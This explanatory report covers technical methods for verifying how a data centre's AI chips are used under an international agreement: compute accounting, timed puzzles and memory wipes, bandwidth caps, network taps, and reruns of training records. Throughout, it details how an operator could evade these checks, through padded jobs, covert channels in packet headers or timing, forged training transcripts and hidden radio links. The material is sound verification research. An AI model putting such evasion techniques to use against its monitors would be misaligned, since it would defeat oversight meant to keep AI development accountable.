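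To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume the declared jobs ran efficiently. It would divide their operations by the number a chip can do in an hour at a high but realistic utilisation, and treat any remaining chip-hours as unexplained. But this can make an honest operator look guilty. The site in the example has 72 million chip-hours in a month. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation and the operator achieved only 40%, the declared work accounts for 57.6 million chip-hours, leaving a fifth of the total unexplained.

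The verifier could reduce such errors by using the best utilisation known for similar jobs on similar clusters. It could also help the operator reach the expected efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since using chips more efficiently saves the operator money. If the two were rival states, this help would mean giving technology to a competitor. Serving customers is a harder case than training, because an operator may have good reasons to sacrifice efficiency for faster answers.

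A verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the energy the chips use, but the energy per operation varies too. Kimpson and colleagues, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a 16-bit operation on an A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. An operator can do its declared work with numbers that take less energy to multiply, let the verifier assume the work took more, and use the difference for hidden work. In pairs of test runs that used the same total energy, one run included hidden 8-bit operations equal to as much as 41% of the 16-bit operations the chip could do at full speed. The theoretical maximum was 116%, which can exceed 100% because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

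The maximum fell to 5.9% under much more favourable conditions. The verifier had to rerun the declared work on similar hardware and know the clock speed of the operator's chips, which no available method can reliably measure. It also had to assume that the hidden work resembled a real language model's and that the chip had been active throughout. If 5.9% held at the 100,000-chip site, the operator could still hide about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations a month, three times the 5% gap. The figure for a whole data centre could be higher or lower, because the study measured individual chips and nobody has extended the calculation to many chips sharing power and cooling.

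Even an exact count of operations would leave some doubt about how chips were used, because they often do more operations than a job strictly needs. During training, the software may discard intermediate results and calculate them again in the backward pass, which can be quicker than fetching them from memory. Repeating the whole forward pass increases the operations needed for training by a third, from six per weight and token to eight. An operator could claim to have done this and use the extra operations for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much recalculation an operator may claim. A complete ban would make training considerably less efficient but would have little effect on inference, which normally needs no recalculation.

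The verifier could also check whether each chip's power pattern matches its declared job, as the chip-level monitors in the previous section do. This check relies less on knowing the utilisation, but an operator might fit a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its usual power pattern.

### Padded and duplicated jobs

The declared total can be wrong as well. An operator that secretly used 5 × 10²⁴ operations could make the totals match by declaring 5 × 10²⁴ operations of work it never did.

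The simplest way to inflate the declared work is to list a job twice. Rerunning a sample of the declared work would confirm that the job produces the claimed result, but not that the operator ran it more than once. Baker and colleagues would search for identical or nearly identical jobs and allow only a few, since an operator can usually save a result and reuse it instead of repeating the job. Slightly altered copies would be harder to find, and a company that tests many small variations of a model may have honest reasons to run nearly identical jobs.

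An operator can also exaggerate how much computation it uses to answer customers. If a small model can predict most of a large model's answers, the operator can run the small one, claim to have run the large one, and use the computation it saves for undeclared work. To prevent this, the verifier could ask for some of the large model's intermediate calculations as well as its answers, and check that it can reproduce them.

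Baker and colleagues think padding is probably the hardest trick to counter. The operator submits a program containing calculations that don't affect the result, then leaves them out when it runs the job. The verifier's rerun gives the right answer but takes more operations than the operator used. A compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip, can find some of these useless calculations, and an AI model could look for others. For a training job, the verifier can also check whether the finished model performs as well as expected from the declared amount of computation. But such predictions are imprecise, and a model may perform poorly just because an honest experiment failed.

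## Timed challenges that show whether a chip is free or busy

Compute accounting can leave some chip-hours unexplained by the declared work. If the operator says the chips were idle during those hours, the verifier needs a way to confirm it. Scher and Thiergart want the accounts to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, so every chip the verifier can confirm as idle or fully occupied helps.

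### Chips that are switched off

A chip without power does no computing, so a power meter is enough to check that it is idle. Suppose the operator in the earlier example shuts down the 8,000 chips that served customers, which drew 11.6 megawatts in total, or about 1.45 kilowatts each. If 400 of them secretly kept running, they would draw about 580 kilowatts from a supply line that should carry almost nothing. The verifier does not have to interpret power patterns, but it must still make sure that no other cable feeds the hall and that nobody removes the chips.

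Few operators will want to leave their chips off, because people and businesses pay for the services that run on them. An agreement that let companies keep serving approved models would be easier to sign than one that shut everything down. But the chips would then be drawing power for legitimate reasons, and the verifier would have to find out how much spare capacity they have. Passive readings of telemetry and current give only indirect evidence of that. A timed challenge gives the chip a task and measures how long it takes.

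### Puzzles that occupy the chip

In a compute challenge, the verifier sends a chip a task that should take a known time on a free chip of that model. A chip that is also doing other work returns its result late. Each task contains a fresh random number, as in a location check.

Monfared and colleagues tested three kinds of puzzle on Nvidia chips. One was proof of work, the method Bitcoin uses, in which the chip looks for an input whose hash falls below a target. If a fraction *p* of inputs qualifies, the search takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and the verifier can check the answer with a single hash. A T4, a small older chip, took longer to solve this puzzle when it was also running a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and longer still with one of 7 billion.

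A chip may also answer late because of bad luck. The time needed to find a solution varies so much that its standard deviation equals its average, so the verifier has to average the times from many rounds and compare the result with a limit. Distinguishing a chip slowed by 20% from an unlucky one, with a 1% chance of error either way, would take roughly 650 puzzles.

Hash puzzles also leave the chip's tensor cores idle. These circuits are dedicated to matrix multiplication, which makes up more than 90% of a language model's arithmetic. Monfared and colleagues therefore built a second puzzle based on multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, and ran it on an H100. Each multiplication requires about 7 × 10¹³ operations, which would take about 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak speed.

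The verifier can check the product without repeating the multiplication. If the operator claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, the verifier picks a random list of numbers *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong product passes one comparison at most half the time, so it passes five at most once in 32. The five comparisons take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication. In the tests, larger language models running alongside this puzzle delayed it more than smaller ones did.

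Adding chips speeds up both of these puzzles, because a hundred chips can search a hundred times as fast as one. A sequential task prevents this. The chip starts with a number *x* and squares it again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *M*:

*x* → *x*² → *x*⁴ → *x*⁸ → … (mod *M*).

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a hundred chips can't finish the chain any faster than one. Cryptographers call this a verifiable delay function because the solver can also provide a proof that lets the verifier check the result quickly.

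One chain occupies only a small part of a chip, so Monfared and colleagues ran up to 256 chains at once, each with about a million squarings. Solving times varied far less than for proof of work, so the verifier needs fewer rounds. However, the squarings run on the chip's general-purpose cores, and a hidden job that runs mostly on the tensor cores may delay them less.

If puzzles of any of these kinds arrive only occasionally, an operator can pause its hidden job, solve each puzzle at full speed and resume. To rule out other work, the verifier has to send puzzles without a break, which wastes the chip's time and electricity. In ten-minute tests with a language model running alongside, all three puzzles raised the power draw, and proof of work and the squarings noticeably reduced the model's output.

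### Filling the memory

A paused job still has to keep its weights somewhere. In a memory challenge, the operator fills the chip's memory with random data, and the verifier asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. Fast, correct answers show that the data is still there, which leaves little room for anything else. The data has to be random so that it cannot be compressed. If it followed a simple pattern, the operator could store the pattern, work out each answer when asked, and use the rest of the memory for something else.

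The verifier needs to request only a small sample of the data. If the operator has discarded 1% of the data, 500 random requests have a 99% chance of including at least one missing piece.

The deadline must also be too short for the operator to fetch the data from somewhere else. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026) gives access times of about 100 nanoseconds for a server's own memory, 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds for another server's memory over a fast data-centre network, and an average of about 3,000 nanoseconds for a small read from one of the fastest solid-state disks.

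With carefully tuned software, the server's network card adds no more than a few hundred nanoseconds of timing noise. If the verifier's timing device sits right at the server's network connection, a detour to another server should add a delay about ten times larger than that noise. In June 2026 Cankaya knew of no demonstration of such a device distinguishing one server's memory from another's.

Monfared and colleagues looked for a much larger delay. They put 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory and had the chip compute a hash that depended on pieces scattered throughout it. Across 550 measurements, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the chip's own, which is long enough to detect over an ordinary internet connection. Reading through the data beforehand, as an operator might do to answer faster, did not hide the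 difference.

They then ran language models on the same chip. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, pushed some of the random data out of the chip's memory, and the answers to the challenge were visibly late. But the test leaves about 20 of an H100's usual 80 gigabytes free, so an undeclared job that fits in that space would not be detected. They also did not try moving the data to a neighbouring AI chip, which can be several times faster to reach than the host's memory.

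Monfared and colleagues give no false-alarm or missed-detection rates for their challenges, and leave the choice of thresholds to future work. Even if the fast and slow answers never overlapped, 550 measurements could at best show that the error rate is below about 0.5%. Their random schedule averages one memory challenge a minute, or 1,440 a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, an honest operator would face about seven false alarms per chip per day, so the verifier would have to repeat a failed challenge before drawing any conclusion.

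### Wiping a server

If the random data fills all of the memory, the challenge also proves that the operator has erased its previous contents. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces this idea to a protocol that Perito and Tsudik published in 2010. Researchers developed it for small devices that might carry malware. In a data centre, erasing the memory would destroy the half-trained weights of a hidden run, unless the operator had saved a copy elsewhere.

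The engineering firm Amodo Design tried this on a server with Nvidia H200 chips in *Memory Wipes*. A full rack can hold about 500 terabytes, and sending in that much random data would take two to three hours over a typical 400-gigabit link, so the firm had the server generate the data from a short seed instead. But an operator might then regenerate the data whenever the verifier asks, and keep its memory free in the meantime.

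Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, designed a way to make regeneration too slow. They compute a value, or label, for each location *n*:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ)),

where *H* is a hash function and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are earlier locations. To replace a missing label, the operator first has to recompute the labels it depends on, then the ones those depend on, and so on. The server stores only labels that take at least *γ* hashes to recompute. If the operator can compute *q* hashes before the deadline, the wipe is secure when

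*q* < *γ*.

This protocol can prove that all but a small part of a device's memory has been erased, whereas an earlier protocol of this kind could prove this for only 1/32 of the memory.

Amodo Design assumed a deadline of one millisecond. The server's main processor managed 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 within the deadline, and the firm set *γ* at 65,536. That is only 1.6 times as many, so an operator with a processor 60% faster than the verifier believed might be able to cheat. A higher *γ* would be safer but slower, because the server has to compute many intermediate labels that it then discards. Treating 130 gibibytes of memory as a single block would have taken 61 hours, with about 2,000 labels computed for each one kept.

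Dividing the memory into many small blocks made the wipe much faster. The firm estimates that wiping one tray of a GB200 rack, with four AI chips in the tray, would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. It scaled this estimate up from its H200 measurements after correcting an earlier analysis that had left out part of the security requirement.

Disks take far longer to fill than memory. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed sharply after the first 12 gibibytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 tray would take over 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might shorten this. Cankaya gives similar ranges for a pod (a group of servers), with tens of minutes for the memory and hours for the disks.

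The server also has to wipe everything at the same time. If it wiped one disk after another, the operator could move hidden data to a disk that was not being tested. Neighbouring trays have to be wiped simultaneously for the same reason.

The wipe can never cover all of a server's memory, because the operating system and drivers needed to carry it out take up some of that memory. Amodo Design expects to reduce the unwiped portion to less than one gibibyte. A gibibyte holds about 500 million 16-bit weights, which is far too few for a frontier model but perhaps enough for a compressed record of recent changes to one. Network switches also have their own memory, and flash drives may have spare capacity that the wipe cannot reach.

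### Known hardware and no helper nearby

All these challenges work only if the verifier knows what the hardware can do. If a server has more memory than the operator declared, the random data will not fill it. If a chip is faster than declared, it can solve a puzzle on time and still have capacity to spare. Inspectors therefore have to open at least a sample of the servers and compare what they find with the declaration.

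The operator must also have no other machine that can answer in time. Until 2019, designers of software-based erasure protocols assumed that nothing could communicate with the device during the test. Ensuring this might require jamming radio signals or putting the device in a metal cage. Bursuc and colleagues then proved that their protocols are secure even if the operator has an outside helper with unlimited memory, as long as the helper is too far away to respond before the deadline.

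In a data centre, a server being tested could retrieve stored labels from the server next to it. Amodo Design's one-millisecond deadline is too short to recompute a label but about 500 times longer than it takes to fetch one from another server's memory. The firm chose one millisecond as a cautious overestimate of the communication delay, and a real system could set a tighter limit. Without one, the verifier would have to disconnect the server from its neighbours during the test, or fill the memory of every machine within reach at the same time so that none has room to store another's labels.

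Distance offers less protection for compute puzzles. If a puzzle takes a second to solve, the operator has time to send it to another city and get the answer back. Monfared and colleagues propose tying the challenge to the small rounding errors characteristic of each chip model, so that a different model would give a wrong answer. They accept that an identical chip elsewhere would still pass. This may not matter if the verifier challenges all declared chips at once, since each would have its own puzzle to solve. A hidden data centre with the same chips could still answer for busy ones.

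### The cost in computing time

Continuous puzzles are poorly suited to long-term use. They account for a chip's whole capacity but leave none for useful work, and switching the chip off would give the same assurance without using electricity. They make more sense for short periods, for example when the verifier wants to confirm that a group of chips works as declared.

In the tests, the 60-gigabyte memory challenge barely slowed the chip or increased its power use. Its main drawback is that it occupies about three-quarters of an H100's memory. That is acceptable for a chip serving a small approved model, but not for one that needs the space.

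A 43-minute wipe every day would use 3% of the computing time, equivalent to leaving 600 of the operator's 20,000 chips idle. Wiping the disks as well would use at least 14%, even if done only once a week, so Amodo Design is looking at data-centre layouts that keep storage separate from the servers. Putting a timing device on every server would also be expensive, and Cankaya regards memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps, which can monitor a larger group of machines from the edge of the group.

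A daily wipe erases a hidden training run's weights, which limits the run to one day's progress. The operator can avoid this by copying the weights off the servers before the wipe and loading them back afterwards, so the wipe is only as effective as the controls on what enters and leaves the servers.

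## Watching and limiting the data that moves between chips

An operator that copies a model's weights off its servers before a wipe usually has to send them over a cable, and one that spreads a training run over thousands of chips has to send gradients between the chips. A verifier can make these cables so slow that training across them is impractical, or leave them fast and fingerprint all the data they carry.

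### A slow link between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips. Chips within a pod keep their normal fast connections, but data can move between pods at no more than 1 megabit a second in each direction. The 8,000 chips that serve customers in the earlier example would form 63 pods.

In ordinary training, the pods would have to exchange gradients at every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at 2 bytes each, the gradient is 2 terabytes, and each pod has to send one and receive one. With a normal 400-gigabit link for each of its 128 chips, a pod could send that in about a third of a second. At 1 megabit (125,000 bytes) a second, it would need

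2 × 10¹² ÷ 125,000 = 16 million seconds,

or 185 days for a single training step.

Text is far more compact than gradients. If a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 17 bits are enough to identify any of them, so a chip that writes 2,000 tokens a second has to send only about 4 kilobytes a second. Scher and Thiergart calculated that training Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, required each pod to send 131 gigabytes of gradients a second. That is about 1.5 million times the 85 kilobytes of text a second that a pod would handle in inference.

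The verifier can check the cap without seeing any code, weights or data. It needs a network switch with a slow and a fast setting, cameras that show which setting is in use, and occasional inspections. Scher and Thiergart think this setup could be ready in under two years, since a crude version only involves unplugging cables.

The cap could also restrict honest operators. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, a full pod would send 4.4 megabits a second, over four times the limit. The operator could compress the text, or the verifier could raise the cap, but a higher cap would let a cheater send data faster by the same factor. Online services also often add about 200 bytes of formatting to each token, which would bring a pod's traffic to roughly 410 megabits a second unless the operator added the formatting outside the pod. Images and video may not fit under the cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest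 keeping many pods to text only and watching the others more closely.

At the restricted speed, loading a trillion-weight model into a pod would take 185 days, so the switch has to allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheater could use these transfers to exchange training updates. To prevent that, the verifier could allow only inbound transfers and check that the hash of the weights matches that of an approved model.

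### Training with little communication

Since 2023, engineers have found ways to train with much less traffic. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then exchange only the overall change in their weights, which they can also round to fewer bits.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) calculated the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres at one step a second. To keep the chips computing 90% of the time, ordinary training needed 183 gigabits a second, while their method needed 0.75, about 240 times less. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on chips in four regions of the United States at about the same speed as in a single data centre. Ordinary training over the same connections was more than ten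 times slower.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. The chips computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. Each site sent only one in 64 of the values in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, an average of 0.22 bits per weight. It saved the rest and added them to later updates.

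If these methods worked equally well for a trillion-weight model, the cap would still make each exchange very slow:

| Method | Bits sent per weight | Steps per exchange | Size of one update | Time to send at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16 | 1 | 2,000 GB | 185 days |
| Douillard and colleagues | 4 | 24 | 500 GB | 46 days |
| Lidin and colleagues | 0.22 | 30 | 27 GB | 2.5 days |

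At 2.5 days per exchange, a 90-day run could fit about 36 exchanges, whereas Covenant-72B had made more than 3,600 by the late stages of its training. Nobody has shown that a large model can learn from so few. In experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, groups of chips trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges, compared with the roughly 35,000 steps that would fit into 2.5 days at the pace of Llama 3.1's training. Even at 500 steps, a model with 1.1 billion parameters did worse than usual, though one with 150 million did about as well.

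Scher and Thiergart had allowed for such progress by assuming that training might come to need 10,000 times less traffic. They chose a cap that would still slow such training about a hundredfold for a model the size of Llama 3.1. Lidin and colleagues reduced traffic about 2,200-fold compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step (16 ÷ 0.22 × 30). The cap therefore still has some margin, though much less than the original 1.5 million-fold gap.

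The margin also depends on the size of the pods. One update for the 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 4.4 hours to send under a cap of 1 megabit a second. For a site with eight chips that compute for 20 minutes between exchanges, the cap would make training about 14 times slower. A pod of 128 chips could do the same computing in little more than a minute but would wait just as long for each exchange, making training roughly 200 times slower. A verifier that allows smaller pods should lower the cap in proportion.

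Better compression could shrink the margin further, but it isn't clear by how much. When Douillard and colleagues rounded updates to 4 bits per value, the model's loss rose by only 0.09%, but with 2 bits it rose by 32%. Lidin and colleagues succeeded with 2 bits for the values they sent, perhaps because their method saves whatever it leaves out. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) puts the requirement between 1 and 5 bits. This estimate is based on small simulations, in which a language model early in its training tolerated the coarsest rounding.

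These methods have not yet produced a frontier model. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train (by the formula *C* = 6*ND*), about 0.5% of the old US reporting threshold, and performs roughly as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) leaves open how far low-communication training can keep up with the largest developers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that the developers using it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A state that already has enough chips would not face that obstacle.

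### Other ways around the cap

An operator could divide the model by layers instead of giving every pod a full copy. Each pod would then pass on its intermediate results for each token, which are much smaller than gradients. Scher and Thiergart considered a model whose intermediate results are 5,000 numbers per token, fewer than a third as many as in Llama 3.1. They calculated that the cap would let through 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the operator could compress the results a hundredfold. Llama 3.1's training processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

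A hidden second link is a more serious threat. Researchers have trained a model with a billion parameters over connections of 500 megabits a second, a speed comparable to a 5G phone's, so an operator might defeat the cap by hiding a radio in each pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing the pods in metal cages that block radio signals.

The cap also doesn't stop training inside a pod. Over 90 days, 128 H100s at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 4 × 10²³ operations, close to the total used to train Covenant-72B. An agreement that bans training at that scale needs smaller pods or another kind of check.

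### Where to put a tap

A cap limits the amount of data but doesn't show what the data contains, so an operator can use the permitted bandwidth for anything. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data. According to Baker and colleagues, tapping the connections between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory, would be very difficult because those connections carry terabytes a second. The connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and have more open designs, but their traffic reveals less about the work.

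Cankaya and colleagues would put their taps on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. They designed the system for sites that serve customers. The taps are meant to make it impractical to get the results of an undeclared job out unrecorded, since a secretly trained model is of limited use if neither the model nor its answers can leave the building. The taps can't prevent such a job from running inside, because the chips can exchange gradients without using those cables.

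### One packet through the gateway

A customer's question arrives at the data centre as an encrypted packet. A gateway decrypts it and passes it to the secure gateway device, the central part of the design. The packet's payload contains the question, and its header contains addresses and other delivery details.

The device first cleans the header. The sender can choose the values of some header fields and so use them to hide a message. Every connection has a port number, for example, and a sender could use port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1. A computer inside the data centre that opens a connection to the outside can typically choose from about 28,000 ports, enough to hide almost 15 bits per connection. The device replaces the port number with a random one and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. It also sets unused padding to zero. The gaps between packets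 could carry a message too, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

Next, the device hashes the payload, usually together with the payloads of other packets, and sends the verifier only the hash. The packet continues to the servers, where a model generates an answer. The answer's packets return by the same route, so the device cleans and hashes them before the gateway encrypts them. The operator has to keep the questions and answers for as long as the agreement requires.

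The verifier can later pick any hash and ask the operator to show what data produced it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and the model produced one answer of 120 tokens and then another of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator finds both answers in its records and sends them, with their questions, to the auditing environment. A computer there runs the model on the questions again, rebuilds the 150 packets and checks whether they give the same hash.

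Hashing many packets together also protects customers' privacy, because a single hashed token would be as easy to guess as the short log entry in the first section. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier working at the speed of a Bitcoin-mining chip could guess almost seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

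### Watching devices that neither side trusts

The processor that computes the hashes belongs to the verifier and can read every question and answer in plain text, so the operator needs to know that it sends out only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues' design uses optical splitters for this, rather than a processor that both sides trust. They cite a survey that found no single way to rule out sabotage by a highly capable adversary during a chip's design or manufacture.

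An optical splitter is a passive component that divides the light in a fibre between two outgoing fibres. It has no processor or software to corrupt. A splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator hashes the same packets and compares the results, so it would notice if the hashing processor added a customer's question to its output. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop the operator from sending light back through its fibre to interfere with the verifier's line.

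The verifier's processor could still send a hidden message by varying when it releases the hashes. To prevent this, the hashes pass through a timing device that the operator controls. The operator might use that device to alter the hashes, so the verifier checks the device's output through another splitter.

The headers also contain random numbers, and if either side chose them alone, it could use them to carry a message. Generating them by a fixed rule would prevent this, but outsiders could then predict the numbers and hijack the connections. The two sides therefore generate the numbers together, using what cryptographers call a coin-flip protocol.

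Each side picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both commitments have arrived, the two sides reveal their numbers and compare them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the operator picked 1011 and the verifier picked 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before it saw the other's number. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly. The devices prepare these numbers in advance so that packets don't have to wait, and both sides use splitters to check that the gateway device puts the right number in each header.

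### Cost and state of development

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed for a site with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation. They used deliberately pessimistic assumptions: every chip generates 2,000 tokens a second, and every token is sent in its own packet with 200 bytes of formatting. The site would send out 40 gigabytes a second. Storing a year of records would take about 1,260 petabytes, or €22.5 million of hard drives, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would need 200 petabytes to keep a hash of every packet, or 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets.

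Hashing at this speed looks feasible with existing parts. A programmable chip that costs about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13% of its circuits, which is more than the 320 gigabits a second the site would send. Cleaning the headers may take more engineering. The paper's software simulation handled only 39 megabits a second, though other researchers have built header-cleaning devices that work at 100 gigabits a second.

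Cankaya and colleagues had not built a hardware demonstration when they published the design in June 2026. They expect that a small team of engineers could build one in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time. The demonstration could use a single server in place of a data centre. Security specialists would then need to attack the device to find out whether it can withstand attacks by a determined state.

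Some information could still leak out. An operator could fake a hardware failure partway through an answer and use the point where the answer stops as a signal. At the expected rate of about 96 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips, this would carry only about 1 kilobit a day. The largest remaining leak is about 40 megabits a second at full load. Even a very small leak could carry the yes-or-no result of a secret job, so the verifier also needs to check that the chips have no spare capacity to run such a job. The design also does not prevent hidden messages from entering the data centre, since customers can write anything in their questions.

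### The two assumptions behind the tap

The design works only if the tapped cables are the only way for data to get out. One 28-terabyte hard drive, the size assumed in the storage estimate, can hold 14 copies of a trillion-weight model, and staff who enter the building to replace broken parts could carry one out. Cankaya and colleagues also mention that data could leave through radio signals, messages sent over the power lines or changes in temperature. Inspectors would have to rule out all of these in a building that the operator controls, and the gateway device can't help them.

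It also assumes that the auditing environment can reproduce the model's outputs exactly. A match between the operator's stored answer and the hash proves only that the answer left the data centre. To show that the declared model produced it, the rerun has to produce the same tokens. If honest reruns sometimes differ, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator can hide information in them.

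## Rerunning samples of declared work

A verifier can check whether the declared model produced an answer by having a trusted computer produce it again. This is called recomputation, and it works for training as well as inference. Once the operator has committed to its records, the verifier picks some of them at random. The operator supplies the inputs, code and weights behind each one, and a computer in the auditing environment repeats the work and compares the result with the record.

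The operator has to commit to its records before the verifier chooses which ones to check. An operator that knew the choice in advance could keep those records accurate and falsify the rest. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, derives the random choice partly from a hash of the committed records, so nobody can know the choice before the commitment exists.

### How many samples are enough

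If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that none of *k* random picks is false is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of picking at least one false record is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the sampling formula used earlier. This gives the 96% chance that Cankaya and colleagues cite for 3,200 samples when one record in a thousand is false. A 95% chance takes about 3/*p* samples, which is 300 if one record in a hundred is false and 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

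The total number of records does not appear in the formula, but the same percentage of false records can hide more work at a larger site. A tenth of a per cent is the work of 20 chips at a 20,000-chip site and of 1,000 chips at a million-chip site. If an agreement is meant to detect a fixed amount of hidden work, the number of samples has to grow with the fleet. Finding 20 chips' worth of false records among a million chips takes about 150,000 samples.

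The records should also represent similar amounts of computation. If an operator puts all its forbidden work into one enormous job and also declares a million small ones, a sample that is equally likely to pick any job will almost certainly miss the enormous one. Dividing all the work into equal-sized pieces before sampling avoids this.

The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 96% to 80%. And if the comparison wrongly rejects 1% of honest records, 3,200 samples from an honest operator produce about 32 false accusations. Most research on recomputation is therefore about making the comparison reliable.

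### Training transcripts

In Shavit's design, the operator keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the training data in the order used, checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals), and the settings, including the seed, which is the number from which the software generates all its random choices.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the run itself. Small rounding differences would also build up until the two runs ended with different weights. Short stretches are more manageable. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that a few training steps are reproducible, apart from rounding, if they start from a committed state and use a committed series of batches. So the verifier picks a checkpoint *W*ᵢ, runs the next *k* steps on the recorded data, and compares the weights it gets, *W*′, with the operator's next checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance between them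 is small:

‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < *ε*.

The tolerance *ε* depends on how far apart honest reruns usually end up.

A checkpoint has to hold more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which checks outsourced fine-tuning, also stores the state of the random number generator, the position in the data, several counters, and the two running averages that the update rule AdamW needs for each trained weight. If each weight and each average takes 4 bytes, a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights, all of them trained, takes up 12 terabytes.

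Suppose the 12,000 training chips in the earlier example save a checkpoint every hour for 90 days. This divides the run into 2,160 segments and produces about 26 petabytes of checkpoints. Rerunning 30 random segments gives a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified a tenth of all segments. The reruns take 360,000 chip-hours, or 15 days on 1,000 chips. This is 1.4% of the compute used in the original run, but 1,000 chips is a large cluster for an inspectorate to own. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the compute needed to rerun each segment but increase the storage needed.

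Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, suggest a way to check a segment that is too large for the verifier to rerun. The operator would rerun the chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments between those checkpoints, and they would repeat the process until a segment is small enough for the verifier to rerun.

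### Forged transcripts

The idea of rerunning segments comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which proposed it as a way to establish who had trained a model. Someone who had stolen the final weights would have to forge a training transcript, and the scheme was meant to make that take at least as much compute as training. But *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) gives examples of transcripts that pass the check even though they contain a step that honest training could not have produced. A forger can also start from supposedly random weights that are already close to the final ones, or craft training data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction.

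A treaty needs an even stronger check, because the forger would be the operator that trained the model. The operator has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit proposes to prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights that a public random generator produces from a short seed.

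Choi and colleagues go further and tie the seed to the training data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₙ), *r*),

where *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the pieces of training data and *r* is a random number that the operator chooses. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the operator changes one letter in one document, it gets a different start and a different order, so it can't wait to see the weights and then write data to suit them.

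Their second tool relies on a habit of neural networks. A model does unusually well on text it has just been trained on, and the advantage fades as training continues. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measure

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*.

In an honest transcript, *M* is typically highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. Invented checkpoints lack this peak. The test needs no retraining, so the verifier can apply it to every segment. Choi and colleagues' new tests, using 1% of the data, require about 1.3% of the original computation.

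The experiments mainly used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps. The tests detected a transcript made by joining two different runs, and one whose later checkpoints were blends of an early checkpoint and the final one. They also detected when the operator had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used.

Undeclared extra data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test the model's memory of a document it doesn't know about. Rerunning the segment where the data was added reveals the addition, even when it is only 5% more data of a different kind, but the verifier has to pick that segment. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data added in a few segments would go undetected. That may not matter for enforcing a limit on computation, but it matters a great deal if the concern is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a few documents can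 be enough to plant.

The data-dependent seed also fails for reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash in advance the answers that the model will write. This is a serious gap, given how much computation now goes into that kind of training. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open problem. The verifier does have one advantage, because the operator has to commit to its transcript without knowing all the tests the verifier will run. Shavit notes that the IAEA doesn't reveal all its methods either.

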